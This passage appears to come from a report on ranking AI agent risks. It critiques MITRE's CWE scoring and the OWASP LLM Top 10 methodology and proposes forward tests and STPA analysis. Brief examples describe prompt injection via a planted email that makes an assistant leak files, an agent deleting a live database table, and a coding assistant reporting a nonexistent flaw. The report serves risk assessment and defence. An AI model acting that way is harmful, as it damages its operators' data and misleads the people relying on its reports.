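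Many of those 134 pairs consist of a frequent, minor failure and a rare, serious one. For a customer with ten deployments, a hazard rated likelihood 4 and impact 2 can have an expected loss of $1,250 to $62,500 a year, while one rated likelihood 2 and impact 4 can have an expected loss of $5,000 to $250,000. These ranges overlap, so no score based on the ratings alone can show which hazard is worse. The company should treat them as tied until it has narrower estimates of how often each one happens and what it costs.

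## Ranking by recorded frequency and severity

Public records seem to supply the missing estimates for software flaws, because anyone can count how often a weakness appears and average the severity of its cases. MITRE has ranked its CWE Top 25 this way since 2019. Agent risks have far fewer records, so the problems that affect the Top 25 are likely to be worse in a ranking of agent risks.

### The formula

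The ranking needs two numbers for each weakness: how many CVE records have that label, and the average CVSS score of those records. MITRE rescales both numbers and multiplies them:

frequency = (count − lowest count) / (highest count − lowest count)

severity = (average CVSS − lowest CVSS) / (highest CVSS − lowest CVSS)

score = frequency × severity × 100

Suppose the counts run from 10 to 4,000 and the CVSS scores from 3.0 to 9.8.

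| Weakness | Records | Average CVSS | Frequency | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 44 |
| B | 400 | 9.0 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 9 |

B has twice the rescaled severity of A, but A has about ten times the frequency. Even if every vulnerability of type B had the maximum CVSS score of 9.8, B would score only 10. At its current severity, B would need about 2,000 records to match A's score.

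Real counts are just as uneven. In MITRE's *2021 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2021), the counts for the 40 highest-scoring weaknesses run from 124 to 3,564, a factor of 29. Their average CVSS scores run only from 5.80 to 9.05, which the formula turns into severities of about 0.47 to 0.88, less than a factor of two. Cross-site scripting ranked second despite having the lowest average severity of the 40. The weakness with the highest average severity, a type of code injection with 128 records, ranked 30th.

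Rescaling also gives any weakness with the lowest count a score of 0, however severe it is. This hardly matters among the 571 weaknesses that MITRE's *2025 “On the Cusp” Weaknesses Insights* (2025) mentions, but in a list of ten agent risks, at least one would always score 0.

A single trivial vulnerability can change the order of other weaknesses if it has the lowest CVSS score in the data. With the ranges above, a weakness with 1,500 records at 6.0 scores 16.5, and one with 800 records at 9.0 scores 17.5. Adding an unrelated vulnerability with a CVSS score of 2.0 changes these scores to 19.2 and 17.8, so the first weakness now ranks higher.

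### The criticism and MITRE's reply

Galhardo, Mell and colleagues (2020), in *Measurements of the Most Significant Software Security Weaknesses*, tested the formula on 17,308 vulnerabilities from 2019, which the NVD had sorted into 124 weaknesses. For every list length, they compared the formula's top weaknesses with the top weaknesses by frequency alone and by severity alone. The formula's list never differed from the frequency list by more than 3 entries, but it differed from the severity list by up to 23. At some lengths, including 20, the formula's list contained the same weaknesses as the frequency list, and that top 20 included only one of the ten most severe weaknesses.

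They also found a smaller fault, which is that the formula scales a weakness's average severity against the lowest and highest scores of single vulnerabilities. Averages are less extreme than single scores, so the scaled values never fill the range from 0 to 1, and severity has even less influence on the ranking.

Galhardo and colleagues proposed rescaling severity between the lowest and highest averages, and taking the logarithm of the count twice:

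frequency = ln(ln(count)) / ln(ln(highest count))

Weaknesses with only one or two records get a frequency of 0. In the worked example, if the lowest and highest averages are 3.0 and 9.8, B's frequency rises from 0.10 to 0.85 and its score rises from 9 to 75. A's score stays at 44, so B now ranks above A.

The new method also changed the real ranking considerably. SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query, rose from 6th to 1st among the more specific weaknesses. Cross-site scripting fell from 2nd to outside the top 20. Galhardo and colleagues also ranked broad and specific weaknesses separately and added the counts of specific weaknesses to those of their broader parents, which may explain some of the movement.

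Whether frequency should dominate depends on what the severity numbers mean. If two weaknesses do equal damage per vulnerability, ten times as many vulnerabilities do ten times the damage. The double logarithm removes most of this difference, so 4,000 records count only 18 per cent more than 400. MITRE's formula keeps the difference in counts but relies on CVSS scores, which are ordinal. It treats B's vulnerabilities as twice as severe as A's, although the real damage could differ by a factor of 1.1 or 1,000.

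Galhardo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a correct ranking to test either formula against, and that deliberately favouring frequency or severity might be more useful than balancing them. Their results show that MITRE's ranking was almost a frequency ranking, but not that their own ranking is better.

MITRE accepted the criticism but kept the formula. In 2021 it wrote that the critique seemed to apply to that year's list too, and that it might choose a new metric for 2022. In 2022 it built an experimental version of the alternative metric, under which several weaknesses in its Top 25 fell by more than ten places. It listed the preference for frequency among the method's limitations and said it would consider changing the metric. MITRE's *2023 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2023), its *2024 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2024) and its 2025 methodology all use the same formula.

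MITRE defends giving rare weaknesses low scores by saying that a mistake developers aren't making shouldn't be on the list. This is sensible for mistakes that really are rare, but the formula counts only mistakes that somebody found and reported.

### The ranking of exploited weaknesses

MITRE also publishes a ranking based on vulnerabilities that attackers have used, taken from the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) started in 2021. According to MITRE's *CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Methodology* (2026), the 2025 edition uses the same formula as the main list, but on 182 records instead of 39,080. The weakness in 11th place had 4 records. From about that point, a difference of one record could change a rank, so MITRE published only the first ten.

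The table combines the record counts in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2026) with the two sets of ranks in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026).

| Weakness | Exploited vulnerabilities | Rank among exploited weaknesses | Rank in the main Top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system command injection | 20 | 1 | 9 |
| Use of memory after its release | 14 | 2 | 7 |
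| Out-of-bounds write | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Missing authentication for a critical function | 11 | 4 | 21 |
| Deserialization of untrusted data | 11 | 5 | 15 |
| Path traversal | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Code injection | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Authentication bypass by another route | 6 | 8 | Not in the list |
| Heap-based buffer overflow | 6 | 9 | 16 |
| Cross-site scripting | 7 | 10 | 1 |

The two orders have little in common. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) lists no exploited vulnerabilities for the third and fourth weaknesses in the main list, cross-site request forgery and missing authorization. The first five weaknesses have 23 exploited vulnerabilities between them, and the next five have 54.

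A company deciding what to fix first might reasonably prefer the exploited list, but this list has gaps too because, as MITRE points out, some attacks are hard to detect. In cross-site request forgery, the attacker tricks a user's browser into sending a valid request to a site that trusts the user, so software that monitors network traffic may not flag it. Such software would often also miss attacks that trick an agent into using its legitimate access.

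CISA's catalogue also misses attacks that others detect. The security company VulnCheck runs vulnerable computers as decoys and records what attackers do to them. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that attackers used 61 newly exploited vulnerabilities against these decoys in the first half of 2026, and that CISA had added only 12 of them to its catalogue.

Small numbers also make the exploited list jump from year to year. Use of memory after its release rose from 9th to 2nd in 2025, and cross-site scripting from 21st to 10th. Both editions used the original labels, so a change in the counting rules doesn't explain these jumps. Attackers may have changed their methods, but the two weaknesses had only 14 and 7 records, so chance could have contributed a lot.

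### Close scores in the main list

The main list has far more data but still contains near-ties. In 2021 the fifth and sixth weaknesses scored 19.55 and 19.54, with 833 and 830 records. Farther down, five more records of average severity would have lifted the 34th weakness to 28th.

Labelling rules can have a much larger effect. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports that improper privilege management dropped out of the 2025 list with 219 records under its own label. Under the previous year's rules, which moved many specific labels up to a broader one, the same data would have given it 633 records and probably kept it in the Top 25.

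### Counts follow search effort

VulnCheck had counted 100,222 recorded vulnerabilities for 2026 by 13 November (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). A separate tracker, CVE.ICU, listed 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in the whole of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people using AI to search for flaws.

APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that at mid-year, the number of CVE records was running more than 46 per cent above the original forecast from FIRST, an association of security response teams. FIRST then forecast about 66,000 records for 2026. It attributed the increase to AI-assisted discovery and changes in how organisations report vulnerabilities.

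In VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026, published vulnerabilities rose by 45 per cent from the previous six months, while newly exploited ones rose by only 10 per cent. The ratio of newly exploited to published vulnerabilities fell to 1.4 per cent. It had been 1.9 per cent a year earlier, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), and 2.7 per cent in late 2023. VulnCheck still put the exploited share at about 1.4 per cent in November.

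This ratio is easy to misread. It divides the number of vulnerabilities that attackers first exploited in a period by the number published in that period, but many of the exploited ones were published earlier. Attackers may also take months or years to exploit those published in 2026. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, deliberately does not calculate the ratio. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the number of vulnerabilities published but not the number exploited.

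Garrity reports that about 200 vulnerabilities became known as exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, roughly the same number as in 2024 and 2025. The rise in discovered vulnerabilities had not yet brought a similar increase in early attacks. AI-discovered vulnerabilities were about as likely as others to be exploited, with 14 confirmed cases among 1,061.

*Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's researchers found AI was changing the types of vulnerability that people discover, as well as the number. The change in types matters because the surge would hardly affect a ranking if AI found more of every type of flaw in equal proportion.

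Suppose the world's software contains 1,000 flaws of each of two types, equally severe. Researchers find and record 40 per cent of the first type and 5 per cent of the second, or 400 and 50 flaws. A new tool then raises the share found for the second type to 60 per cent. The second type now has 600 records and ranks above the first, although programmers are making the same mistakes as before.

Counts of exploited vulnerabilities also depend on how much effort goes into recording them. Garrity notes that the rise in exploited vulnerabilities from 2024 closely matches growth in cases involving plugins for WordPress, the website software. That growth came after three security companies began issuing many more CVE numbers for such plugins. Attackers may have exploited many of these flaws before they had CVE numbers, but a catalogue organised by CVE number could not have listed them then.

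Agent records are even more prone to this problem, because a few sources supply so many of them. If researchers at the Agent Incident Registry's largest source spent a year testing agents' memory instead of their tools, memory poisoning could rise in a frequency ranking without becoming more common in practice.

### Rank intervals and tiers for agent risks

Anyone who ranks agent risks by count and severity should publish the formula, the labelling rules, and the count and average severity of every candidate, including those left off the final list. MITRE's 2021 figures for 40 weaknesses are a good example, since readers can recalculate every score from them. They should also show the ranking under at least one other reasonable formula. If a risk ranks second under one formula and ninth under another, its position depends mostly on the choice of formula.

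Each rank also needs an interval. If two risks are equally common and their records are independent, their counts will usually differ by less than twice the square root of their sum. In the list of exploited weaknesses, command injection has 20 records and path traversal has 10. The difference of 10 is less than 2 × √30, or about 11, so it could be due to chance. Code injection has 7 records, 13 fewer than command injection. That difference is more than 2 × √27, or about 10.4, so command injection clearly ranks higher.

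To turn these comparisons into a rank interval, an analyst counts how many of the other risks are clearly ahead and how many are clearly behind. Applied to the counts of the ten exploited weaknesses, this gives wide intervals:

| Weaknesses | Published ranks | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 1 | 1 to 6 |
| The next five | 2 to 6 | 1 to 10 |
| The last four | 7 to 10 | 2 to 10 |

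The true intervals are probably even wider. Ten weaknesses make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally common, about two pairs would appear different by chance. Severity averages from so few records add uncertainty. Records also tend to arrive in groups, for example when one researcher reports a dozen similar flaws. An analyst with the full data can allow for the last two problems by recalculating the ranking a thousand times, each time from whole sources drawn at random with repeats. The middle 95 per cent of each risk's ranks then forms its interval.

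Agent incidents often have several codes. When comparing how often two codes occur, the analyst should leave out any record that has both, because it adds one to each count and so can't help rank them.

Risks that the data can't separate belong in the same tier, but ties can overlap. Command injection is tied with path traversal, which is tied with code injection, yet command injection is clearly ahead of code injection. A safe rule is to start a new tier only where every risk above the line is clearly ahead of every risk below it. By this rule, the ten exploited weaknesses form a single tier, and a note can record that command injection is clearly ahead of the last four.

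A ranking of agent risks by realized harm would face similar limits today. The Agent Incident Registry has 184 records with realized harm, about as many as MITRE's exploited list. Dividing them among ten categories instead of dozens would put more records in each, but even counts of 40 and 30 would be too close to rank reliably.

Intervals and tiers account only for chance, so they can't correct for where people searched. The publisher should rank attacks and accidents in actual use separately from researchers' reports, and show both rankings. Separate rankings for coding agents, office assistants and other kinds of system would also help, because a company may run only one kind. If all the risks in a ranking fall into one tier, the publisher should list them alphabetically, with the counts beside them.

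## Checking a ranking against what happens

A ranking can put the wrong risks first even if its intervals are carefully calculated, so someone has to compare it with events. Lambros and Wilson did this for the 2026 LLM Top 10. Lambros co-leads the list and Wilson founded it, so both have a stake in the result. The list covers models inside applications, but anyone who checks a list of agent risks will face the same problems.

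### From 7,714 records to a ranking

Lambros and Wilson collected 7,714 records from three public vulnerability databases and from AIAAIC, the database of AI harms and controversies. Three language models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) labelled each record with whichever of the 20 candidate risks it fitted, if any. This gave 6,639 records a usable label.

Most of the 6,639 records that OWASP describes as "real-world AI security incidents" are listings of flaws rather than incidents in the usual sense. Vulnerability databases, which list flaws whether or not anyone suffered harm, supplied 6,297 of them, or 95 per cent. The other 342 came from AIAAIC. The data therefore mostly show which flaws people found and published, although the security engineer Advait Patel told ReversingLabs that they show what has caused real-world harm.

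To measure how often the labels were right, a reviewer checked 323 of them by hand and worked through a separate sample of 1,200 records. Precision is the share of records placed in a category that belong there. It was 93 per cent for prompt injection and supply chain, 31 per cent for hidden context exposure and 13 per cent for vector and embedding weaknesses, which concern the databases that models search for related text.

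The reviewer labelled each of the 1,200 records before seeing the models' votes, and disagreed with the models' consensus on about 900 (75 per cent). After seeing the votes, the reviewer's final decisions differed from the consensus on only 553, so the reviewer must have switched to the models' label on about 350 records or more. Some of these switches probably corrected mistakes, but others may have come from anchoring on the models' votes, which labelling the records first was meant to prevent. Lambros and Wilson say the study's central limitation is its reliance on one reviewer, who also works on the project.

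### Correcting the counts

Because the labels contain so many errors, Lambros and Wilson did not rank the risks by raw counts. They used a statistical model to estimate how many records truly belonged to each risk. The basic calculation is:

estimated true count = labelled count × precision / recall

Suppose the models label 100 records as embedding weaknesses with a precision of 13 per cent, so 13 of the labels are right. If those 13 are half of all the true cases (a recall of 50 per cent), there are 26 true cases. If they are a tenth, there are 130.

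Lambros and Wilson write that risks with low precision "get large upward corrections". This is wrong, because low precision always lowers the estimate and only low recall can raise it. Elsewhere they correctly say that a category with 30 per cent precision looks busier than it is. The mistake may be only in the explanation, and readers can check the calculation because the code is public.

Recall is a bigger problem. For 16 of the 20 risks, Lambros and Wilson had no direct measurement of recall among the AIAAIC records, so they assumed that it was about 1 per cent. Each correctly labelled AIAAIC record therefore stands for about 100 real ones. The assumed range is wide, and its middle 90 per cent runs from one record in 34 to one in about 2,000. The assumption lets a handful of news stories outweigh hundreds of security advisories, although Lambros and Wilson describe it as conservative.

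The paper also gives conflicting accounts of the records that fit none of the risks. One passage reports that the models put 2,394 records in this group. Another says that the classifier never used the group and assigned every record to a risk, although about 38 per cent of the reviewer's sample fitted none. If the second passage is right, a large part of the raw counts comes from records that fit none of the listed risks.

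The statistical model produced 16,000 plausible sets of true rates and ranked the risks in each. The table shows the five risks on which the experts and the records disagreed most, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Risk | Rank in the experts' vote | Rank in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1 to 2) | 12 (4 to 18) |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 (2 to 7) | 16 (6 to 20) |
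| Exploitation of MCP tool interfaces, through which models call outside tools | 7 (5 to 9) | 16 (6 to 20) |
| Misinformation | 13 (9 to 16) | 2 (1 to 5) |
| Weaponized LLM abuse | 17 (13 to 20) | 8 (3 to 15) |

Most of the intervals in the last column are so wide that a single rank is misleading. For example, prompt injection ranks 12th in the records, but the data are also compatible with 4th place.

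### How weak the agreement is

Lambros and Wilson measured agreement between the two rankings with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which counts near matches as partial agreement. They left out three risks because nearly all the records for each came from one kind of source. For the other 17, kappa was 0.20, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the rankings may agree no better than chance.

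For a sense of scale, take a simpler case in which two groups each pick ten risks from the same 20. If they picked at random, they would share five on average. An ordinary kappa of 0.20 would mean they shared six, and the ends of the interval would correspond to about four and eight. The paper's kappa compares positions in a ranking, so it does not mean that the experts and the records share six of their top ten.

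The two rankings also measure different things, since the experts scored importance and the records can show only how often a risk appears. A rare but disastrous risk should rank high with the experts and low in the records, so weak agreement doesn't mean either ranking is wrong.

In RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026), Lambros advises companies to spend first where the vote and the records agree, because two independent sources support the same choice. But the sources are not fully independent, since the voters may have read about many of the same cases. Some agreement will also occur by chance. Two random rankings of the 20 risks would have an 81 per cent chance of sharing at least one risk in their top fives. Lambros's further advice, to give more weight to a company's own data than to any published ranking, is safer.

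People also differ on where the vote and the records agree. Michael Bargury of Zenity says in OWASP's September announcement that they "agree most clearly" on Excessive Agency. When Lambros and Wilson discuss agreement, they name Sensitive Information Disclosure, which is near the top of both rankings, and three candidates near the bottom, but they don't mention Excessive Agency.

### What "robust" means

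Despite the weak agreement, Lambros and Wilson conclude that the expert ranking is "robust". Their main evidence is a comparison of classifiers. Four language models relabelled the reviewer's sample, and a model would count as better than the original labelling only if it had higher balanced accuracy, which weights each category equally however rare it is. Lambros and Wilson fixed this rule before running the models, so they could not choose a convenient measure afterwards. The original labelling scored 0.863, and the four models scored between 0.691 and 0.744.

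The correlation between the order of risks in the original labelling and the order in the reviewer's labels was 0.918, where 1 means an identical order. None of the models did clearly better.

These results suggest that another classifier would produce much the same ranking from the records. They don't show that the experts are right, because neither the contest nor the correlation used the experts' vote.

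The contest was a fairly weak test, even of the records. Three of the four competing models had also labelled the original records, so they were likely to repeat some of the same errors. All four date from 2024 or 2025, and much stronger models were available by August 2026. The reviewer's labels were treated as correct, although the reviewer had often changed a label after seeing the models' votes.

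A smaller check is more relevant to AI agents. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative supplied 46 agent incidents that it had collected separately. Classifying them against the same 20 risks reproduced only 26 per cent of the existing labels. Lambros and Wilson present this as modest corroboration, but a method that reproduces so few labels can't rank agent risks reliably.

### How the vote and the records became one list

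The published list depends on the weights as well as the labels. Lambros and Wilson put each risk's rank in the expert vote and its estimated rate in the records on a common scale, then weighted the vote 0.75 and the records 0.25. ReversingLabs reports that the project leaders favored the vote because the list is a consensus product and one noisy year of data shouldn't override practitioners' judgment.

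The effect is easiest to see in a simplified score that uses only the ranks. Prompt injection scores 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75, and misinformation scores 0.75 × 13 + 0.25 × 2 = 10.25. A lower score means a higher place on the list, so prompt injection is far ahead. With equal weights the two would score 6.5 and 7.5, and if the vote's weight fell below about 45 per cent, misinformation would move ahead. Publishing the list under several weights would have tested its robustness much more directly than changing the classifier did.

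By the same arithmetic, persistent memory poisoning scores 7 and MCP tool interfaces score 9.25. Both score higher than misinformation, but the working group kept them off the list as new candidates. Misinformation may therefore be on the list as much because of that decision as because of its many records.

Merging risks also affects the ranking. When the working group merged a narrow risk into a broader one, it added together their rates in the records and kept the better of their two ranks in the vote, so a merge could move the broader risk up the ranking but not down.

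The table shows how the ten entries moved. The groups are those that Lambros and Wilson could separate statistically.

| Risk | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Basis for the 2026 position | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | Vote and records | Top |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Vote and records | Top |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Vote and records | Middle |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | Vote and records | Middle |
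| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | Vote alone | Middle |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | Vote alone | Bottom |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Vote and records | Bottom |
| Hidden context exposure | 7 | 8 | Vote and records | Bottom |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | Vote alone | Bottom |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | Vote and records | Bottom |

Unbounded consumption, in which a user or attacker makes an application run up excessive computing costs, climbed the most. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP attributes the rise to the resources and costs involved. Those may be good reasons to worry about it, but Lambros and Wilson ranked it by the vote alone, without using the records, because they couldn't estimate how many cases the labelling had missed.

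The exact positions near the bottom mean little. Unbounded consumption reached the top five in about a third of the 16,000 calculations, and the four risks below it did so in fewer than one in twenty. Lambros and Wilson decline to rank those four, but OWASP's list does rank them, so readers could easily mistake the difference between 7th and 10th place for a finding.

Lambros and Wilson treat the top two risks as tied. Their main method puts prompt injection first, but a simpler method based only on ranks puts sensitive information disclosure first.

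### The "defense effect"

OWASP acknowledges that incident counts alone would have left prompt injection out of the top ten. It attributes the low count to companies' strong defences and calls this a "defense effect", Invicti reports.

Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts at one kind of attack and defences stop 99 per cent of them. They make 100 attempts at another kind and all of them succeed. Each kind succeeds 100 times and might leave the same number of public records, but without defences the first would succeed a hundred times as often as the second.

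Even then, the count would correctly measure the harm that remains. A company would have good reason to keep its defences against prompt injection, but not necessarily to buy more. Anyone publishing a ranking therefore needs to state whether it orders risks with or without existing controls in place.

There are at least two other explanations. Lambros argues in RockCyber that vulnerability databases record a specific flaw in a specific version of a product. Prompt injection often has no faulty version and no patch, because the model is processing text normally. If he is right, successful attacks may be common but missing from the databases.

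The labelling may also undercount prompt injection, because each model assigned each record to a single risk. If a planted email makes an assistant reveal private files, a model could label the record by its cause, prompt injection, or by its result, sensitive information disclosure. If the models tended to choose the result, they would undercount prompt injection. Lambros and Wilson found a similar overlap between prompt injection and hidden context exposure, since attackers often expose an application's hidden instructions to write a better injection.

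Evidence could distinguish between these explanations. If defences are responsible, companies' logs should contain many attempted attacks but few successful ones, and companies with weak defences should suffer more successful attacks per run than similar companies with strong ones. If the databases are missing incidents, the logs should contain many successful attacks that nobody published. Testing the labelling explanation requires no new data, because Lambros and Wilson published the text of 6,142 records. Someone could count how many records under other labels also describe an injected instruction.

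Until someone does this, no count of records can lower prompt injection's rank, because a high count would support its first place and a low count would look like evidence that defences work. But strong defences don't always make a risk rare in public databases. Companies work hard to protect confidential data, and sensitive information disclosure still ranks near the top of the records.

The explanation is also hard to reconcile with Steve Wilson's own statement to ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their prompt injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Both claims can be true only if other controls, such as limits on what a model can access, prevent most of the damage.

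Lambros and Wilson also explain the other mismatches without faulting the experts' ranking. They argue that memory poisoning and attacks on MCP interfaces are too new to have many records, while misinformation and weaponized abuse have too many because their definitions are broad. Each explanation is plausible, but Lambros and Wilson don't independently test any of them.

At least one of these explanations looks incomplete. Lambros and Wilson attribute the 863 records of weaponized abuse largely to deepfakes, disinformation and similar harms. But AIAAIC supplied only 342 labelled records in total, so at least 521 of the 863 must have come from vulnerability databases, which mainly contain software flaws. Many of those records may be mislabelled.

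### Misinformation, the opposite case

Misinformation appears in many records but received few votes. Lambros and Wilson estimate a 99 per cent probability that the rankings by records and by votes really differ on it. Invicti treats this difference as a warning that companies underestimate the risk, and quotes the statement in OWASP's list that the failure "lands more often than the vote assumes".

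The 99 per cent figure concerns only whether the rankings differ, so it doesn't support that conclusion. Lambros and Wilson warn that it does not measure how underrated misinformation is. Much of misinformation's high rank comes from the AIAAIC records, for which nobody measured precision. If misinformation is one of the 16 risks with an assumed recall of about 1 per cent, that assumption could have put it in second place.

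The misinformation category also mixes different problems. A political deepfake belongs there because it is false, but it could equally count as weaponized abuse, because someone made it to do harm, or as a bypass of safety filters through images or video. A company running an agent worries instead that the agent will act on its own false statement or persuade an employee to act on it. For example, Invicti describes a coding assistant that wastes three hours of an engineer's time by reporting a serious flaw that doesn't exist.

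Two people could test whether the experts underrate this risk by independently relabeling the AIAAIC records to separate deliberate fakes from wrong answers that somebody relied on. If many cases of reliance remained, the experts would have good reason to reconsider their ranking. If nearly all the cases were deliberate fakes, the records would provide little evidence about the risk that most companies face.

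### Agreement with the past is not prediction

Even perfect agreement with these records would not show that experts can predict harm, which they need to do if their list is to guide next year's spending. The records describe past events, and experts who had read about those events could reproduce their order from memory.

Hospitals have compared expert lists of possible failures with incident reports for longer than AI developers have. Many use failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team lists the ways a process can go wrong and scores each failure for severity, frequency and how hard it is to detect. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) tested the results of two such teams, which had studied the use of two antibiotics in English hospitals.

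The teams' lists covered 13 of the 22 relevant incidents reported over the previous three years. Seven of the nine they missed involved doses that staff had failed to give, which was the most commonly reported failure. The teams' frequency scores also bore little relation to the number of reports, although staff may not have reported many minor failures.

This should have been an easy test for the teams, because the incidents had already happened in their own hospitals. Evidently, people who know a process well can still miss some of the ways it fails.

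Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, found similar gaps at a British cancer centre. A team of seven listed 36 ways that radiotherapy for lung cancer could go wrong. Of 38 incidents reported over two years, 13 matched nothing on the list, and nine of those were delays or problems with appointment times. The team had concentrated on errors in planning and giving treatment, much as security specialists concentrate on attacks.

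The ranking of the failures also depended on the method. Gilmore and Rowbottom ranked them once by multiplying the three scores and once by severity first, and only four failures appeared in both top tens. Treating the wrong patient was in the top ten by severity but not by the multiplied scores. Anyone testing a ranking therefore has to choose the method in advance, or they could pick whichever one fits the outcomes.

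After comparing their list with the incidents, Gilmore and Rowbottom added four failures to it. The longer list therefore fits those incidents better, but only later incidents can show whether it better predicts what will go wrong.

### A forward test

A forward test compares a ranking with events that happen after the ranking is fixed. Researchers already run forward tests on scores that predict which software vulnerabilities attackers will exploit. No one seems to have published a forward test of an agent risk list yet. There has been little time to test the Agentic Top 10 this way, since its first full year ends on 9 December 2026.

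A test for 2027 could work as follows:

1. Before the year starts, the organisers publish the ranked list, including rejected candidates, and a definition of each risk. They also state what the order means, such as the expected number of harmful incidents.
2. They fix the period and the sources. The test might count events that happen in 2027 and become public by the end of June 2028, since some take months to come out.
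3. They decide what counts as harm. Realized harm is a better outcome than the number of published flaws, which depends on how hard researchers look.
4. Two people label each incident without seeing the ranking, and a third settles disagreements by a written rule.
5. The organisers compare the list with simple alternatives, using a measure they chose at the start.

The registry by Kumar and colleagues could supply many of the incidents, and its decision rules for the codes ASI01 to ASI10 could serve as the fixed definitions. Its records often have several codes, so the test would also need a rule for dividing an incident among them, such as counting an incident with two codes as half an incident for each.

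A useful measure is the share of later harm that falls under the top few entries. Suppose ten risks, A to J, cause 100 harmful incidents in 2027:

| Risk | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 10 | 30 | 5 | 15 | 12 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 5 |

The experts had ranked A, B and C first, while a company that used only the 2026 counts would have chosen B, E and I.

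| Ranking | Top three | Share of 2027 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | A, B, C | 45% |
| Last year's counts | B, E, I | 52% |
| Random order | Varies | 30% on average |
| Best possible | B, D, E | 57% |

The experts' ranking beat the average random order but did worse than ranking by last year's counts, which took almost no effort to produce. A company choosing three risks to work on would have gained nothing from the vote.

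The comparison with last year's counts matters because risks often persist. If B caused the most harm in 2026 and again in 2027, any sensible list would include it. Experts add information only if they notice changes that the old counts can't show, such as a new kind of tool that makes D more common.

One year's results would still be weak evidence. Of the 120 possible sets of three risks, 21 would have captured at least 45 per cent of the incidents, so about one random order in six would have matched or beaten the experts. The gap between the experts' ranking and the ranking by last year's counts could also be due to chance. Both rankings have B in their top three, so the gap comes from the 15 incidents under A and C and the 22 under E and I. With these proportions, it would take about 300 incidents to separate the two rankings clearly, and the registry has only 184 records of realized harm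 from more than four years.

The test would be more informative if the organisers ran it for several years or scored several lists on the same incidents. They could also ask the experts to predict each risk's share of incidents, since ten predicted shares contain more information than a ranking. Two experts might both rank B first, with one predicting 30 per cent of incidents and the other 12 per cent, but one prediction would be closer to the actual share.

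The test should count incidents and also add up losses, because one destroyed database may cost more than a hundred small errors. But a single huge loss could decide the result, so the organisers should publish both measures and say in advance which matters more.

The Agentic Top 10's definitions have been public since December 2025, so researchers could try out its ranking on the incidents of 2026. They would already know about many of those incidents when they chose the sources and the measure, so they should publish these choices before anyone labels the cases, and treat the result as practice for a proper test.

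### When a list changes what happens

A good list could fail a forward test because people acted on it. If OWASP warns companies about a risk and they all protect themselves, that risk will cause little harm and its high rank will look like a mistake. This is the defense effect again, but here the organisers can prepare for it.

Researchers can ask companies before the test which controls they have, and record blocked attempts as well as successful ones. If the ranking predicted well and companies acted on it, attempts should stay common for the top-ranked risks, while harm falls mainly at the companies that added controls. If both attempts and harm are rare, the experts probably overestimated the risk.

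A list that predicts harm accurately may also fail to be useful, for example if it leads companies to buy controls that don't work. A less accurate list might still help if it prompts them to remove permissions that no agent needs. Researchers could measure usefulness by randomly assigning teams to receive the ranked list, receive the same risks in alphabetical order, or carry on as usual.

After six months, the researchers would test every team's agents with the same simulated failures, including attacks and accidents such as an unauthorised deletion. They would measure how much damage each team's controls prevented and what those controls cost. If the two groups with a list did equally well and both did better than the third, the definitions would have helped but the ranking would have added nothing. Simulated failures would give an answer sooner than waiting for real ones, because most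 teams will probably not have a serious incident in any six-month period.

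## Estimating probabilities and losses for one deployment

A company that runs one coding agent needs to know which controls would prevent more loss than they cost. That depends on what its agent can reach, so instead of using an industry-wide ranking of risks, the company can estimate how often each failure might happen in its own deployment, what the failure would cost and how much each control would reduce the expected loss.

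### Describing the agent and finding scenarios

The team starts by writing down the agent's tools, permissions and overseers. Suppose an online shop has an agent that fixes bugs. It reads bug reports, including some from customers. It runs commands on a server, has a key to the live database and can rent cloud computers. A developer reviews its code before release, but nobody approves individual commands.

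The team then looks for ways this arrangement could cause a loss. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, covers both attacks and accidents like the Replit deletion. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed.

In STPA, the team names the losses it wants to avoid and draws a diagram of who controls what. Here the developer controls the agent, and the agent controls the database and the cloud account. For each command, the team asks how it could cause harm in four ways:

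| How a command can cause harm | Example for the shop's agent |
|---|---|
| It doesn't happen when it should | The agent changes the database without making a backup |
| It happens when it shouldn't | The agent deletes a table in the live database |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent deletes old records before it has copied them |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The agent leaves rented computers running after a test |

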